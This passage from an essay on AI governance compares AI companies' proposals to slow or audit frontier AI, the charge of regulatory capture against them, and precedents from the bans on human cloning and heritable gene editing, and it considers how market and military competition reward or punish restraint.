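| Amodei, September | How fast AI becomes more capable | Embedded evaluators and governments |
| Amodei, November | Use of new models to build their successors, and risky training or releases | The US government |
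| Altman and Brockman, November | How far AI exceeds human ability | Not specified |

All of these proposals address the capability of AI or the pace of its development, and none directly addresses how familiar the resulting world would be. An AI that developed slowly and passed every audit could still end most paid work, while a far more capable one could work only on malaria vaccines. Altman and Brockman come closest to the case for familiar conditions when they warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But they are talking about the AI, and a machine that people don't understand can still do very ordinary things. A slower pace would still help an outcome-conservative policy, because it would reduce the harms of rapid change and leave more time for trials.

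### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, according to VandeHei and Allen. In September he had told the companies that they were free to slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval.

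Critics of the companies who hold different views from his share part of his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports regulation but argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also pushes everyone to go faster.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one. Yet Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A rule that benefits the company that proposed it can still be good, as long as that company doesn't write the details or choose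 the inspectors. The people who set the pace of AI should have no commercial interest in the result, just as Britain's experts on mitochondrial donation had none.

Sacks's alternative is weaker. In the race model, a team that adds precautions by itself mainly makes another team more likely to win. Liability would give companies a good reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but nobody could sue over a catastrophe that killed everyone.

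### Cloning and edited babies

Restraint sometimes survives competition. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration calling on its members to prohibit human cloning. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect said it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so the biology no longer looks like an absolute barrier. Nearly three decades after Dolly, there is still no confirmed human clone.

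Heritable gene editing is a harder test, because the tools are cheap and some parents would have a medical reason to use them. The scientist He Jiankui breached the restrictions in 2018 by editing embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born that year and a third child later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the US, a budget clause that Congress has to keep renewing stops regulators from considering applications for trials of heritable editing.

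Since 2025, companies have openly pursued heritable editing. Manhattan Genomics says it wants to prevent inherited disease. The Wall Street Journal reported that another company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million by late 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, and had looked at places with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will first research whether editing can be safe. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

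This record is encouraging, since the only confirmed breach led to three births and a prison sentence, and no rush of imitators followed. But the temptation to cut corners, in the terms of the race model, was fairly small. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can use embryo testing instead, and a country with a few edited babies gains no advantage over its neighbors for decades, if ever. AI offers much larger and faster rewards. A single breach could also matter far more, because an unrestricted AI could affect everyone rather than one child.

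### Where competition rewards restraint

Competition can even favor a restriction if customers dislike unfamiliar results. In the late 1990s, British supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand foods because shoppers objected, although American farmers were planting more of these crops every year. Patients might choose a hospital whose AI offers well-understood treatments, and parents might choose an AI tutor that doesn't try to redesign their children. Voters can reward governments for protecting jobs and customs. But this pressure has limits, since European farmers kept feeding their animals imported modified soy, which shoppers rarely noticed.

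Amodei calls the favorable kind of competition a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to fit in. The pressure on companies works best for practices that employees and customers can see.

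It should be easy to keep an AI within familiar conditions when it is developing malaria vaccines or curing cancer, because the patients want familiar lives anyway. This is less clear for treatments that extend life. Many people say they don't want to live to 150, but a country that banned such treatments might lose its richest and most determined patients to one that sold them.

The pressure is stronger for paid work. A company that refuses to replace its staff with AI may go bankrupt even if its customers would rather deal with people, because many customers will still choose the lower price. Countries face similar pressure if full automation makes their rivals' economies grow faster, as RAND's estimate suggests. A government could tax companies for replacing workers or share the proceeds, but this would be harder if companies could move abroad.

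AI companies face the most direct penalties for restraint when military rivalry is involved. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging them to resist, and such coordination could make one company's refusal more effective.

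Promises between countries are a poor safeguard without inspection. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Evaluators inside AI companies would be an improvement on that, but they would have to work in military laboratories too, where a restriction on outcomes might be especially hard to verify. A government could show inspectors an outcome-conservative AI and run an unrestricted copy somewhere else.
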